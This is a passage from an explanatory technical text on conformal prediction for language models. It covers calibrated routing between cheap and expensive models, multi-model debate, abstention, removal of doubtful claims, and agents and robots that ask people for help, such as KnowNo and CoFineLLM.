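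Uddin and Bauer routed questions between Mixtral-8x7B and GPT-4, which cost 24.5 times as much per question. On GSM8K, which consists of grade-school mathematics problems, they allowed a failure rate of 30%. The gate sent 36.7% of test questions to Mixtral, with a failure rate of 28.0%. A threshold tuned on validation data without a safety margin sent 59.6%, but its failure rate of 31.7% exceeded the limit. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the limit was 20%. The gate sent 90.3% to Mixtral, with a failure rate of 19.1%, and cut costs by 87%. The limits are loose partly because the text of a question is a weak predictor of whether it is safe. On GSM8K, the regression ranked a random safe question above a random unsafe one only 57.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

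"Failure" here means that Mixtral is wrong and GPT-4 is right, so questions that both get wrong count as safe. Suppose Mixtral gets 28 of 100 routed questions wrong, and GPT-4 would have got ten of those wrong as well. The failure rate is then 18%, although 28% of the answers are wrong. This definition suits a user who wants to know how much accuracy they lose by using the cheaper model, but it doesn't bound errors among the answers given. Counting all of Mixtral's wrong answers as failures would do so, but the gate would then route fewer questions to Mixtral.

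The stated 90% confidence is also not fully justified, because Uddin and Bauer take the lowest cut-off that passes the test, and every unsafe cut-off has its own chance of passing by luck. Fixed sequence testing, starting from the strictest cut-off, would correct this. They mention it but don't use it here.

### Calibrating the result of a debate

Some systems ask several models and act when they agree, but models that see each other's answers can converge on a wrong one. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, had Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B debate ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro. In each of four rounds, every model stated a probability for each option. From the second round on, it also read a summary of the previous answers. The models initially disagreed on 1,963 of the 4,158 test questions, and on 469 of those (23.9%) all three ended up agreeing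 on a wrong answer.

The method, Conformal Social Choice, averages the three stated probabilities for each option and uses one minus the average as the score. In the version for a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Wang and colleagues argue that designers should calibrate this combined output rather than the individual models. The system acts when the set contains one option, passes larger sets to a person and flags empty sets as anomalies.

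Even when the models all agree on an answer, the prediction set can contain several options. For engineering questions at α = 0.05, the cut-off after the last round was 0.995, so the set included every option with an average probability of at least 0.005. It contained a single option only when each of the other nine fell below that level. The cut-off had been 0.975 after the first round, and it rose because the models became more confident during the debate even on questions they got wrong.

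After the last round, 3,434 unanimous answers were right and 586 were wrong. The prediction sets contained several options for 31.9% of the right answers and 81.9% of the wrong ones. A system that deferred in those cases and acted on the remaining unanimous answers, about 2,445, would be wrong on 106 of them, or 4.3%, compared with 14.6% for a system that acted on every unanimous answer.

The guarantee doesn't ensure this measured improvement, which varies between subjects. In law, coverage was 96.4%, above the 95% target, but the gate accepted only about 18 of 506 unanimous answers, and four of those 18 were wrong. In mathematics, the gate deferred only four of 35 unanimous wrong answers.

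Wang and colleagues state that their guarantee covers the sets in a round chosen beforehand, but not the accuracy of singletons. It also does not cover a system that stops the debate at the first singleton, because a wrong singleton could appear in each new round. With that stopping rule, singletons that appeared before the last round were right 90.0% to 96.8% of the time, depending on the subject, but only 6.2% of law questions ever produced one.

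A plain threshold did about as well as the sets. Requiring a top average probability of 0.95 would have deferred 79.4% of the unanimous mistakes and 26.8% of the unanimous correct answers. Those figures imply that the threshold would act on about 2,630 answers with an error rate of 4.6%, which is more answers than the sets act on and a slightly higher error rate. Wang and colleagues therefore base their case for the sets on the coverage guarantee and the shortlist given to reviewers.

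### Why open-ended answers are harder

Suppose the clinic wants a language model to reply to patients, and a patient asks when the clinic opens on Saturday. The usual procedure would score every possible reply and keep those that meet the cut-off, but the number of possible replies has no limit. Many replies also mean the same thing, so "9 am", "nine o'clock" and "We open at nine" would take up three places in a set though they are the same answer. The model's probabilities are also a poor guide, because the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a correct reply of two sentences can easily have a lower probability than a wrong one of two words.

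A practical alternative is to ask the model the same question several times and build the set from its answers. If each answer is correct with probability $p$, the chance that $k$ independent answers are all wrong is

$$(1-p)^k$$

If each sampled answer is independently correct with probability $p$, the chance that all ten samples are wrong is 2.8% for $p = 0.3$ but 60% for $p = 0.05$. If the model never produces a correct answer, more sampling doesn't help. If the samples contain no correct answer for 15% of questions, sets built from those samples can cover at most 85% of questions, whatever the cut-off.

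Su and colleagues avoided the ceiling on GSM8K by adding a catch-all option. The first model listed its four most likely answers, and the system added "Others" to make a five-way multiple-choice question. The router kept 32.9% of the questions for the first model, and its accuracy was 77.9%, 1.1 points below the reasoning model's. A set that includes "Others" can cover the correct answer without identifying it, so it works for routing but not as a reply.

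### Sampling until the set is good enough

Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, calibrate the sampling process itself. For each prompt, the system repeats three steps until it stops or runs out of its sampling budget:

1. Sample an answer from the model.
2. Discard the answer if its estimated quality is too low or if it is too similar to one already in the set. Otherwise, add it.
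3. Stop if the estimated confidence that the set contains an acceptable answer is high enough.

The three thresholds for quality, similarity and confidence are the settings to calibrate. On the calibration prompts, an "admission function" $A$ decides whether an answer is acceptable. For reports on chest X-rays, it compares the findings with those of a radiologist. The *Learn then Test* procedure then looks for thresholds that satisfy

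$$\mathbb{P}\Big(\mathbb{P}\big(\text{some } y \in \mathcal{C}(X) \text{ has } A(y)=1 \mid \text{calibration set}\big) \ge 1-\alpha\Big) \ge 1-\delta$$

With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, at least 90% of prediction sets contain an acceptable report, for at least 95% of the calibration sets the user might have drawn. If the sampling budget is too small for the target, no thresholds pass and the method provides no useful sets. *An Empirical Study of Conformal Prediction in LLM with ASP Scaffolds* (2025), which applies the method to reasoning problems, notes that a set can also be empty.

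The guarantee is that the set contains at least one acceptable answer. A set of five reports meets it even if only one is acceptable, but a system that picked from that set at random would be wrong four times in five. Quach and colleagues therefore add a second calibrated step that marks individual phrases or sentences as likely to be correct, which helps a radiologist who edits the drafts.

### Ranking repeated answers

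*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) uses the frequency of an answer to measure confidence. The method needs no access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial providers withhold. The system asks the model each question ten times, groups equivalent answers and ranks the groups from largest to smallest. A simple program can recognise "42" and "42.0" as the same number, but free text may need another language model to compare meanings. The nonconformity score is the rank of the correct answer, or infinity if the answer never appears. If the calibrated cut-off is 2, the prediction set contains the two most frequent answers.

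The main output is a single number for the whole system, its reliability level:

$$\frac{\#\{i \le n : S_i = 1\}}{n+1}$$

This level is slightly below the share of calibration questions on which the most frequent answer is right. If a person checks 50 answers and accepts 47, the level is 47/51, or 92.2%. It applies to a system that always gives its most frequent answer, so it covers errors among the answers given. If the clinic sent replies only when all ten samples agreed, the error rate would be different and need its own calibration.

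The reliability level, which Mouzouni presents as a guaranteed lower bound on accuracy, is slightly below the true accuracy only on average over calibration sets. For any one calibration set it can easily be too high, because the level comes from that set. On MMLU, for example, GPT-4.1 had a level of 83.4%, but its most frequent answer was right for only 79.8% of the test questions. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the level was 69.9% and the test accuracy was 64.6%. On the other three benchmarks, the level was below the test accuracy.

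Mouzouni suggests that 50 to 100 quick human checks are enough. If 47 of 50 answers are correct, the exact binomial calculation gives 95% confidence that accuracy is at least 85%, well short of 92.2%. Checking only the top answer also doesn't provide the scores for the sets, because when that answer is wrong, the checker has to find the rank of the correct one. The experiments used between 82 and 500 calibration questions per benchmark, and answer keys, program tests or a language model replaced human checkers.

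GPT-4.1's prediction sets missed the 90% coverage target on MMLU (83.8%), film recommendations (79.2%) and HumanEval (70.7%). None of 20 samples was correct for 15.2%, 20.8% and 26.8% of these questions, respectively, so sets of sampled answers could not reach 90%. When more than 10% of calibration scores are infinite, a conformal method with this target must return every possible answer. Mouzouni's sets contained only sampled answers, so the guarantee did not apply. Coverage was above 96% on all five benchmarks for questions that the model answered correctly at least once, but a user can't identify those questions in advance. The MMLU result is uncertain because a comparison of scoring rules gives 98.0% coverage for the same model and target, and Mouzouni doesn't explain the difference.

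More samples make the ranking more stable but not more accurate when the model's most likely answer is wrong. If the model gives one wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time, the wrong answer becomes more likely to rank first as the number of samples grows.

### Declining to answer

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, study a system that either gives one answer or abstains. In their experiments, Gemini Pro answered each question several times and judged which of its answers matched. The system returns the answer with the most matches if the number of matches reaches a cut-off, and otherwise abstains.

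Conformal risk control sets the cut-off, with the same loss as for the clinic's gate, so the guarantee is

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{the system answers and is wrong}) \le \alpha$$

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues call this quantity the hallucination risk and describe it in their introduction as the proportion of hallucinations in the responses. But the formula averages over all questions, including those on which the system abstains, so it doesn't bound the error rate among the answers given.

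The guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets. To protect users against an unlucky set, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues propose dividing the calibration data into parts, computing a slightly adjusted cut-off from each and using the strictest. With three parts, the risk is at most $e\alpha$ with 95% probability. For α = 0.05, this limit is 13.6%, much looser than the 5% limit on the average risk. They also describe methods with tighter limits.

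The agreement score itself seems useful. On Temporal Sequences, a dataset with some long answers, the system abstained less often with this score than with scores based on the probability of the text. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, the two kinds of score did about equally well.

To limit errors among the replies it sends, the clinic could fix a cut-off on this score in advance, such as requiring all ten samples to agree, and certify it with the binomial calculation.

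### Deleting doubtful claims

Abstaining discards a long reply even when most of it is right. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) instead splits the reply into claims, gives each a confidence score and deletes those below a cut-off, which are the most likely to be false.

A reply corresponds to a prediction set containing every possibility that would make the reply true. A vaguer reply has a larger set, and an empty reply's set contains every possibility. For example, "We open at nine on Saturdays and close at one" allows only one pair of opening and closing times. If the method deletes the closing time, the reply allows any closing time after nine.

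To calibrate the cut-off, the method gives each calibration reply a nonconformity score equal to the confidence score of its highest-scoring false claim. Any cut-off above that score leaves only true claims. Suppose a reply has four claims with confidence scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and only the third is false. Its nonconformity score is 0.6. With 19 calibration replies and α = 0.1, the cut-off is again the 18th smallest of the nonconformity scores. If the cut-off is 0.7, this reply keeps its first two claims and loses the other two, although the fourth is true.

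The method guarantees that all remaining claims are true with probability at least $1-\alpha$. This is more useful to a patient than a guarantee that one of several replies is acceptable, but a reply with no claims left also counts as a success because it contains no false ones. If the method deletes every claim in 60 of 100 replies, the ten errors that $\alpha = 0.1$ allows could all be among the other 40, so one in four of the replies that patients receive could contain a false claim. The remaining claims may also fail to answer the question.

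*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends this work to reasoning. Mohri and Hashimoto judge each claim separately, so their method may delete one step in a calculation but keep a later step that depends on it.

### Who decides what counts as correct

Calibration requires each answer to be marked correct or incorrect. Multiple-choice answers can be checked against a key, but a person or program must compare open-ended replies with a reference answer. For TriviaQA, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues counted how many words of the reference appeared in the reply. For longer answers, they asked a language model to rate the similarity from 1 to 10 and used a small set of hand-labelled pairs to calibrate the rating at which two answers count as a match.

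A model acting as judge can be badly wrong. In Mouzouni's HumanEval experiment, GPT-4.1 approved 91.5% of the programs it had written, but only 64.6% passed their tests, so it approved at least three-quarters of the programs that failed. Mouzouni avoided this problem by running the programs to get the verdicts for calibration, but then sorted the answers into just two groups, "pass" and "fail". The free-text answers to TruthfulQA similarly fell into "correct" and "incorrect". A system in use can't group its answers like this unless it already has a way to check them.

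A guarantee based on a judge's verdicts limits only the errors the judge detects. For example, if the judge detects a quarter of the wrong replies and never rejects a correct one, a certified error rate of 5% could mean that 20% of the replies are wrong.

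## Robots and agents that act in many steps

Suppose the clinic lets a language model book appointments as well as route messages. To make a booking, the model has to find the patient's record, choose a doctor, pick a free slot, enter the booking and send a confirmation. A system that chooses an action, observes the result and chooses again is called an agent. One wrong choice can spoil the booking, so the clinic needs to know how often all five choices are right.

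### Why 95% at each step is not 95% for the task

If the prediction set at each step contains the right action with probability 95%, and misses at different steps are independent, all five sets contain the right action with probability

$$0.95^5 \approx 0.774$$

Nearly one booking in four then includes a miss. Over 50 steps, only 7.7% of tasks would have no miss at all.

Steps are rarely independent. If every miss falls on the same 5% of bookings, perhaps because those patients' records are out of date, the other 95% have no misses. If no booking has more than one miss, only 75% have none. Coverage at each step doesn't determine where the true figure lies between these limits. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, show the same problem for confidence. In their example, an agent takes two steps that depend on the same coin flip, and correctly gives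 each a 50% chance of success. Multiplying these gives the task a 25% chance. But if both steps succeed on heads, the true figure is 50%, and if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, it is zero.

The clinic could divide its error level among the steps. If each of five steps misses at most 1% of the time, at most 5% of bookings include a miss, no matter how the steps depend on one another. But under the same 5% limit, each step of a 50-step task could miss at most 0.1% of the time, and the clinic would need at least 999 calibration tasks before it could rule out any action.

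The agent's actions cause a further problem because they change what it sees next. If it opens the wrong patient's record at the first step, every later step starts from a situation that may be unlike anything in the calibration data. The new steps and the calibration steps are then no longer exchangeable.

### A robot that asks when several options remain

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, address these problems with KnowNo, a method for robots that take instructions in ordinary language. In their opening example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. KnowNo handles each decision as follows:

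1. A language model reads the instruction and a description of the scene, then lists four possible actions, A to D. The system adds option E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model reads the list as a multiple-choice question. Its probabilities for the five letters become the scores of the options.
3. The prediction set keeps every option whose probability reaches a calibrated threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, a person picks the right option from the set, or stops the robot if the right option is missing.

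Scoring single letters avoids the bias against long answers. Option E is correct when none of the four actions the model generated is right, so the list always has a correct answer. In that case, the person tells the robot what to do. But this works only if E is in the prediction set, so the model has to give E enough probability when its four actions are wrong.

Ren and colleagues calibrated on 400 scenarios and wanted 99% confidence that coverage with that particular calibration set would meet the target. To be 99% confident of at least 85% coverage with that many scenarios, a user has to set the target to about 89%, based on the Beta distribution described earlier.

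### Calibrating on the worst step of each task

For tasks with several steps, KnowNo treats the whole task as one calibration case. Someone works through each calibration task correctly, and the method records the probability that the model gives to the right action at every step. Only the lowest of these probabilities matters. If $x_t$ is the situation at step $t$ and $y_t$ the right action, the task's nonconformity score is

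$$s = 1 - \min_t \hat{p}(y_t \mid x_t)$$

Suppose the right actions in one booking had probabilities of 0.95, 0.88, 0.40, 0.91 and 0.97. The booking's score is 1 − 0.40 = 0.60, from the third step. If 19 calibration bookings give a cut-off of 0.85 at α = 0.1, then at each step of a new booking the agent keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.15.

All five sets contain the right action exactly when the lowest of the five probabilities is at least 0.15, which is when the booking's score is at or below the cut-off. This happens for at least 90% of bookings, by the argument from ranks. The steps within a booking can depend on one another in any way, because only the bookings have to be exchangeable. The agent can also build each set when it reaches that step, without knowing the later steps.

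The calibration tasks only contain situations that follow correct actions, but this is enough for the proof. As long as each set contains the right action, the agent either takes it without asking for help or learns it from the person, so the next situation also follows correct actions. In the proof, a task fails the first time a set omits the right action, and what happens afterwards isn't covered.

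With this method, 19 calibration tasks are enough for a 5% error level, however long the tasks are. But the cut-off is based on the hardest step of each task and also applies to the easy steps, so the agent may ask for help it doesn't need.

### Results with models from 2023

Most of the experiments used PaLM-2L, a Google model from 2023. In simulation, a robot arm moved blocks and bowls following instructions that were vague about the object, the number or the place. Each method had 200 trials per setting and a target success rate of 85%. KnowNo's success rate stayed closest to the target overall. One alternative, asking the model whether it was certain, gives the user no way to set the success rate.

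Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo on real robots with Simple Set, which keeps the most probable options until their probabilities add up to a chosen total. They set that total so that both methods produced the right plan equally often.

| Task | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Steps with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food (target 75%) | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% |
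| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen tasks (target 85%) | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Ren and colleagues report that KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less help than the baselines. These figures seem to be percentage points, since the paper describes a drop in help from 72% to 58% as 14%. The largest reduction occurred in the simulation, and only at some success rates.

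The robots still asked for help often, at least once in 92% of the 50 trials of the sorting task. GPT-3.5 tended to favour options D and E whatever they contained. With it, 87% of plans for the kitchen tasks were still right, but 86% of the tasks needed help. Many instructions were ambiguous by design and the models are old, so these rates are a poor guide to how often a current model would ask.

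### What "completed" includes

The guarantee covers tasks completed with a person's help, so it doesn't limit how often the robot is wrong when it acts alone. In the kitchen, the robot acted alone on 33% of tasks, and 13% of all plans were wrong. Some of those failures may have been harmless because a person saw that the right option was missing and stopped the robot. But if all of them happened when the robot acted alone, it was wrong on 39% of the tasks it did alone. Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, likewise describe KnowNo as limiting the risk of task failure without verifying individual actions.

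The guarantee also depends on several assumptions. New tasks must come from the same distribution as the calibration tasks, so a robot calibrated in one kitchen has no guarantee in another. The person must always pick correctly. If the robot asks at 58% of steps and the person errs on one request in 20, the completion rate on three-step tasks falls from 75% to about 69%. The description of the scene must include every relevant object, and the robot must be able to carry out its plan. In the kitchen experiment, the plan was right 87% of the time, but the robot completed only 76% of tasks, below the 85% target.

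Sometimes several actions are acceptable. If someone asks for a soda, either the Coke or the Sprite on the table will do. KnowNo then calibrates on whichever acceptable action the model rates highest, so the set contains that action with the target probability. In a task with several steps, however, each choice affects which actions are acceptable later. During calibration, the robot always takes the highest-rated acceptable action. The guarantee covers every step of a new task only if the person also picks the highest-rated acceptable option each time, even when they would prefer another. Ren and colleagues show the options in order and ask people to do this. If the model rates the Coke higher but the person picks the Sprite, the proof no longer covers the remaining steps.

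### Training a planner to ask less

KnowNo leaves the language model unchanged. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, train the model to produce sets with a single action. They add a penalty to the usual training objective, which rewards high probability for the right action. If δ is the current threshold, the penalty for one decision is

$$\begin{cases} \max\{p_{\text{rival}} - \delta,\; 0\} & \text{if } p_{\text{right}} \ge \delta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

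where $p_{\text{rival}}$ is the highest probability of any wrong action. The penalty applies only once the right action is in the set, and it then pushes the strongest rival out. The method recalculates δ at intervals, because the model's probabilities change during training.

The tests used a Gemma 3 model with one billion parameters in a simulated grid. The agent had six actions, such as turning left or picking something up, and received missions such as "put the yellow ball next to the red key". Wang and colleagues trained on 4,000 missions, calibrated on 400 and tested on another 400. Before training, the model kept all six actions in every prediction set, so it deferred to a helper at every step. Its coverage was 100%, above the 95% target, but it never chose an action itself.

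Ordinary training greatly reduced the requests. Each cell in the table gives the figure for ordinary training first, then the figure for training with the penalty.

| Target | Steps with help | Missions without any help | Missions with a correct plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7% → 1.0% | 76.3% → 92.2% | 96.1% → 97.0% |
| 90% | 7.2% → 4.4% | 60.0% → 70.3% | 97.3% → 97.6% |
| 95% | 12.7% → 9.7% | 41.2% → 49.8% | 98.7% → 98.7% |
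| 96% | 14.4% → 13.3% | 37.8% → 38.3% | 98.8% → 99.0% |
| 95%, new environments | 11.7% → 6.0% | 58.9% → 71.7% | 95.1% → 98.1% |

The penalty helped in every row, though hardly at all at the 96% target. Even when the agent asked for help at only one step in ten, half the missions needed help at some point. At the 95% target, 1.3% of missions had a wrong plan and 49.8% ran without help, so at most 2.6% of the unaided missions went wrong, compared with the 10% that the guarantee alone would have allowed.

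Success rates were well above the targets. At the 85% target, the excess was 12 percentage points, but split calibration on 400 missions should exceed its target by at most about 0.25 points on average if there are no ties. One possible reason is that the agent took its top choice whenever no action reached the threshold.

The last row covers 80 missions in smaller grids with unfamiliar objects, run with the threshold from the original grid. Success stayed above 95%, although the guarantee didn't apply. The new missions may have been easier, because the model with ordinary training also needed less help on them.

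### Agents that answer questions in several rounds

An agent that answers questions can follow several actions at once, while a robot has to commit to one. Si, Jang and colleagues (2025) use this freedom in *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* to combine a fast, cheap model with a slower, more expensive one. In each round, a small Llama model reasons through the question and answers it. GPT-4o then checks the answer and corrects it if needed, but writes no reasoning, which keeps the cost down. A small network decides whether to accept the Llama answer, accept GPT-4o's answer or start another round, with at most four rounds in total. If several of these choices pass a threshold, the system follows all of them and returns a set of up to eight answers.

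Si and colleagues train the network to lower the cost while meeting a coverage target. They adjust the threshold during training, much as adaptive conformal inference does, and then recalibrate it on 200 held-out questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia pages, the method cost 6.6 cents for the whole test set at a 90% target. Two versions that added the threshold to a network trained without it cost 7.5 and 7.8 cents. At an 80% target, all three cost about the same. Si and colleagues report savings of up to 30% across their tests.

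Their definition of coverage is generous, because it counts a question as covered if no sequence of choices would have produced the right answer. If a fifth of the questions were of this kind, 90% coverage would mean only 70% of the sets contained the right answer. The HotpotQA sets held 2.35 answers on average, so a system that had to act on a single answer would still need a way to choose one.

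An agent that looks for more information each round also has to decide when to stop. If it stops as soon as its answers look good, every round is another chance to stop too early, as in the debates between models. *Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proposes MiCP, which divides an allowance for such mistakes among the rounds. In each round, the agent searches Wikipedia, samples 15 answers and stops if they agree strongly enough. If it reaches the last round without stopping, it adds "Can't Answer" to its prediction set. A set counts as covered if it contains the right answer or, when no sampled answer is right, "Can't Answer".

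Suppose α = 0.1, and for 20% of questions the agent never samples a right answer. The method then lets the agent stop before it has found a right answer on at most 10% of that 20%, or 2% of all questions. It might allow 0.5% in the first round and the rest later. The final sets may omit the right answer for 10% of the other 80%, or 8% of all questions, which brings the total to the allowed 10%. Zhou and colleagues try many ways of dividing the allowance on 300 separate questions and keep the one that best balances few rounds against correct answers.

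The agent could take at most three rounds, and coverage met the target in nearly all tests. With Qwen3.5-9B, it used an average of 2.56 rounds on HotpotQA and 1.78 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions come from templates. The prediction sets contained an average of 10.8 and 7.3 answers, respectively, and 43 on the harder MuSiQue questions. Stopping early reduced the number of searches, but users can rarely tell which answer is right from sets this large.

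### Do agents' confidence signals reveal failing runs?

All these methods need a signal that separates likely mistakes from likely successes. Coverage holds without one, but the agent then asks for help at the wrong moments or at every step, as with the untrained Gemma model. Lin and colleagues tested such signals on four models in three experiments, with runs of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far.

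They also found overconfidence late in the runs, but averaging over all stages hid it. Suppose an agent always says it has a 70% chance of success, but it succeeds 80% of the time early in its runs and only 40% late in them. If three-quarters of the measurements come from early stages, the average success rate is 70%, so the agent looks perfectly calibrated.

These findings concern agents' stated confidence. KnowNo uses probabilities for a short list of options, and these may be more informative than stated confidence. But many agents write their actions freely instead of choosing from a list, and many commercial providers withhold probabilities, so stated confidence may be all a designer has. A designer should therefore check that it ranks failing runs below successful ones before using it to decide when an agent should defer.

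Whole-task coverage is also an average over tasks, so it can be much lower for long tasks than for short ones. Separate cut-offs for long and short tasks would correct this, but an agent often doesn't know how long a task is until it finishes.

An agent's confidence, like the size of a prediction set, doesn't show why it is uncertain. Lin and colleagues add unreliable tools to the usual causes, ambiguity and missing knowledge. If a patient asks for "the usual doctor", the agent may resolve the ambiguity by asking the patient. If the calendar has returned outdated slots, the agent should query it again. Lin and colleagues argue that the most useful quantity is how much an intervention would improve the outcome, which can differ between two runs that are equally likely to fail.

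### Long tasks, irreversible steps and outdated calibration

Longer tasks need higher coverage at each step. If steps are independent, each needs 99.8% coverage for the prediction sets to include the right action at every step in 90% of 50-step tasks. Sets with coverage that high have to include actions that are very unlikely to be right. Requests for help also add up. An agent that asks for help at 1% of steps, independently, finishes 61% of 50-step tasks without help, but one that asks at 10% of steps finishes only 0.5%.

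Worst-step calibration counts any miss as a failed task, whether or not the mistake can be repaired. This is too strict for mistakes the agent can repair, such as a failed search, after which it may try again and still complete the task, and too lenient for mistakes that nobody can undo. A deleted record counts the same as an appointment at the wrong hour, even though the clinic can move the appointment but may not be able to recover the record. The simplest protection is to require a person's approval for every irreversible action, whatever the size of the prediction set.

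Some errors matter even when they are rare, and Samani and Atkeson recommend checking for these without relying on the language model. They cite a 2023 study in which GPT-4 planned how to rearrange blocks, and its first plans were valid for 40 of 100 problems. When GPT-4 checked plans itself, it accepted 38 of 45 invalid ones. A program that checks each plan against the rules would reject all 45. Such a program can't tell which bowl a person means, so the robot still has to ask them.

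Calibration also goes out of date when the model changes, because a new model gives different probabilities. In Wang and colleagues' grid, the six actions are fixed, so a user can run the new model on the old missions and compute a new threshold. But in KnowNo, the model writes the options, so option B may be right on the old list and wrong on the new one, and someone has to label the scenarios again. Labeling 400 multi-step scenarios took Ren and colleagues about four hours, and it would take much longer for tasks with dozens of steps.

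Samani and Atkeson advise users to re-estimate reliability after every change and to record what changed, because several things often change at once. For example, when one group moved its 3D-printing agents to a new printer, the documentation the agents received changed too. The clinic's random audits would also have to check every step of an unaided booking, because a confirmation can look correct even when the agent opened the wrong patient's record.
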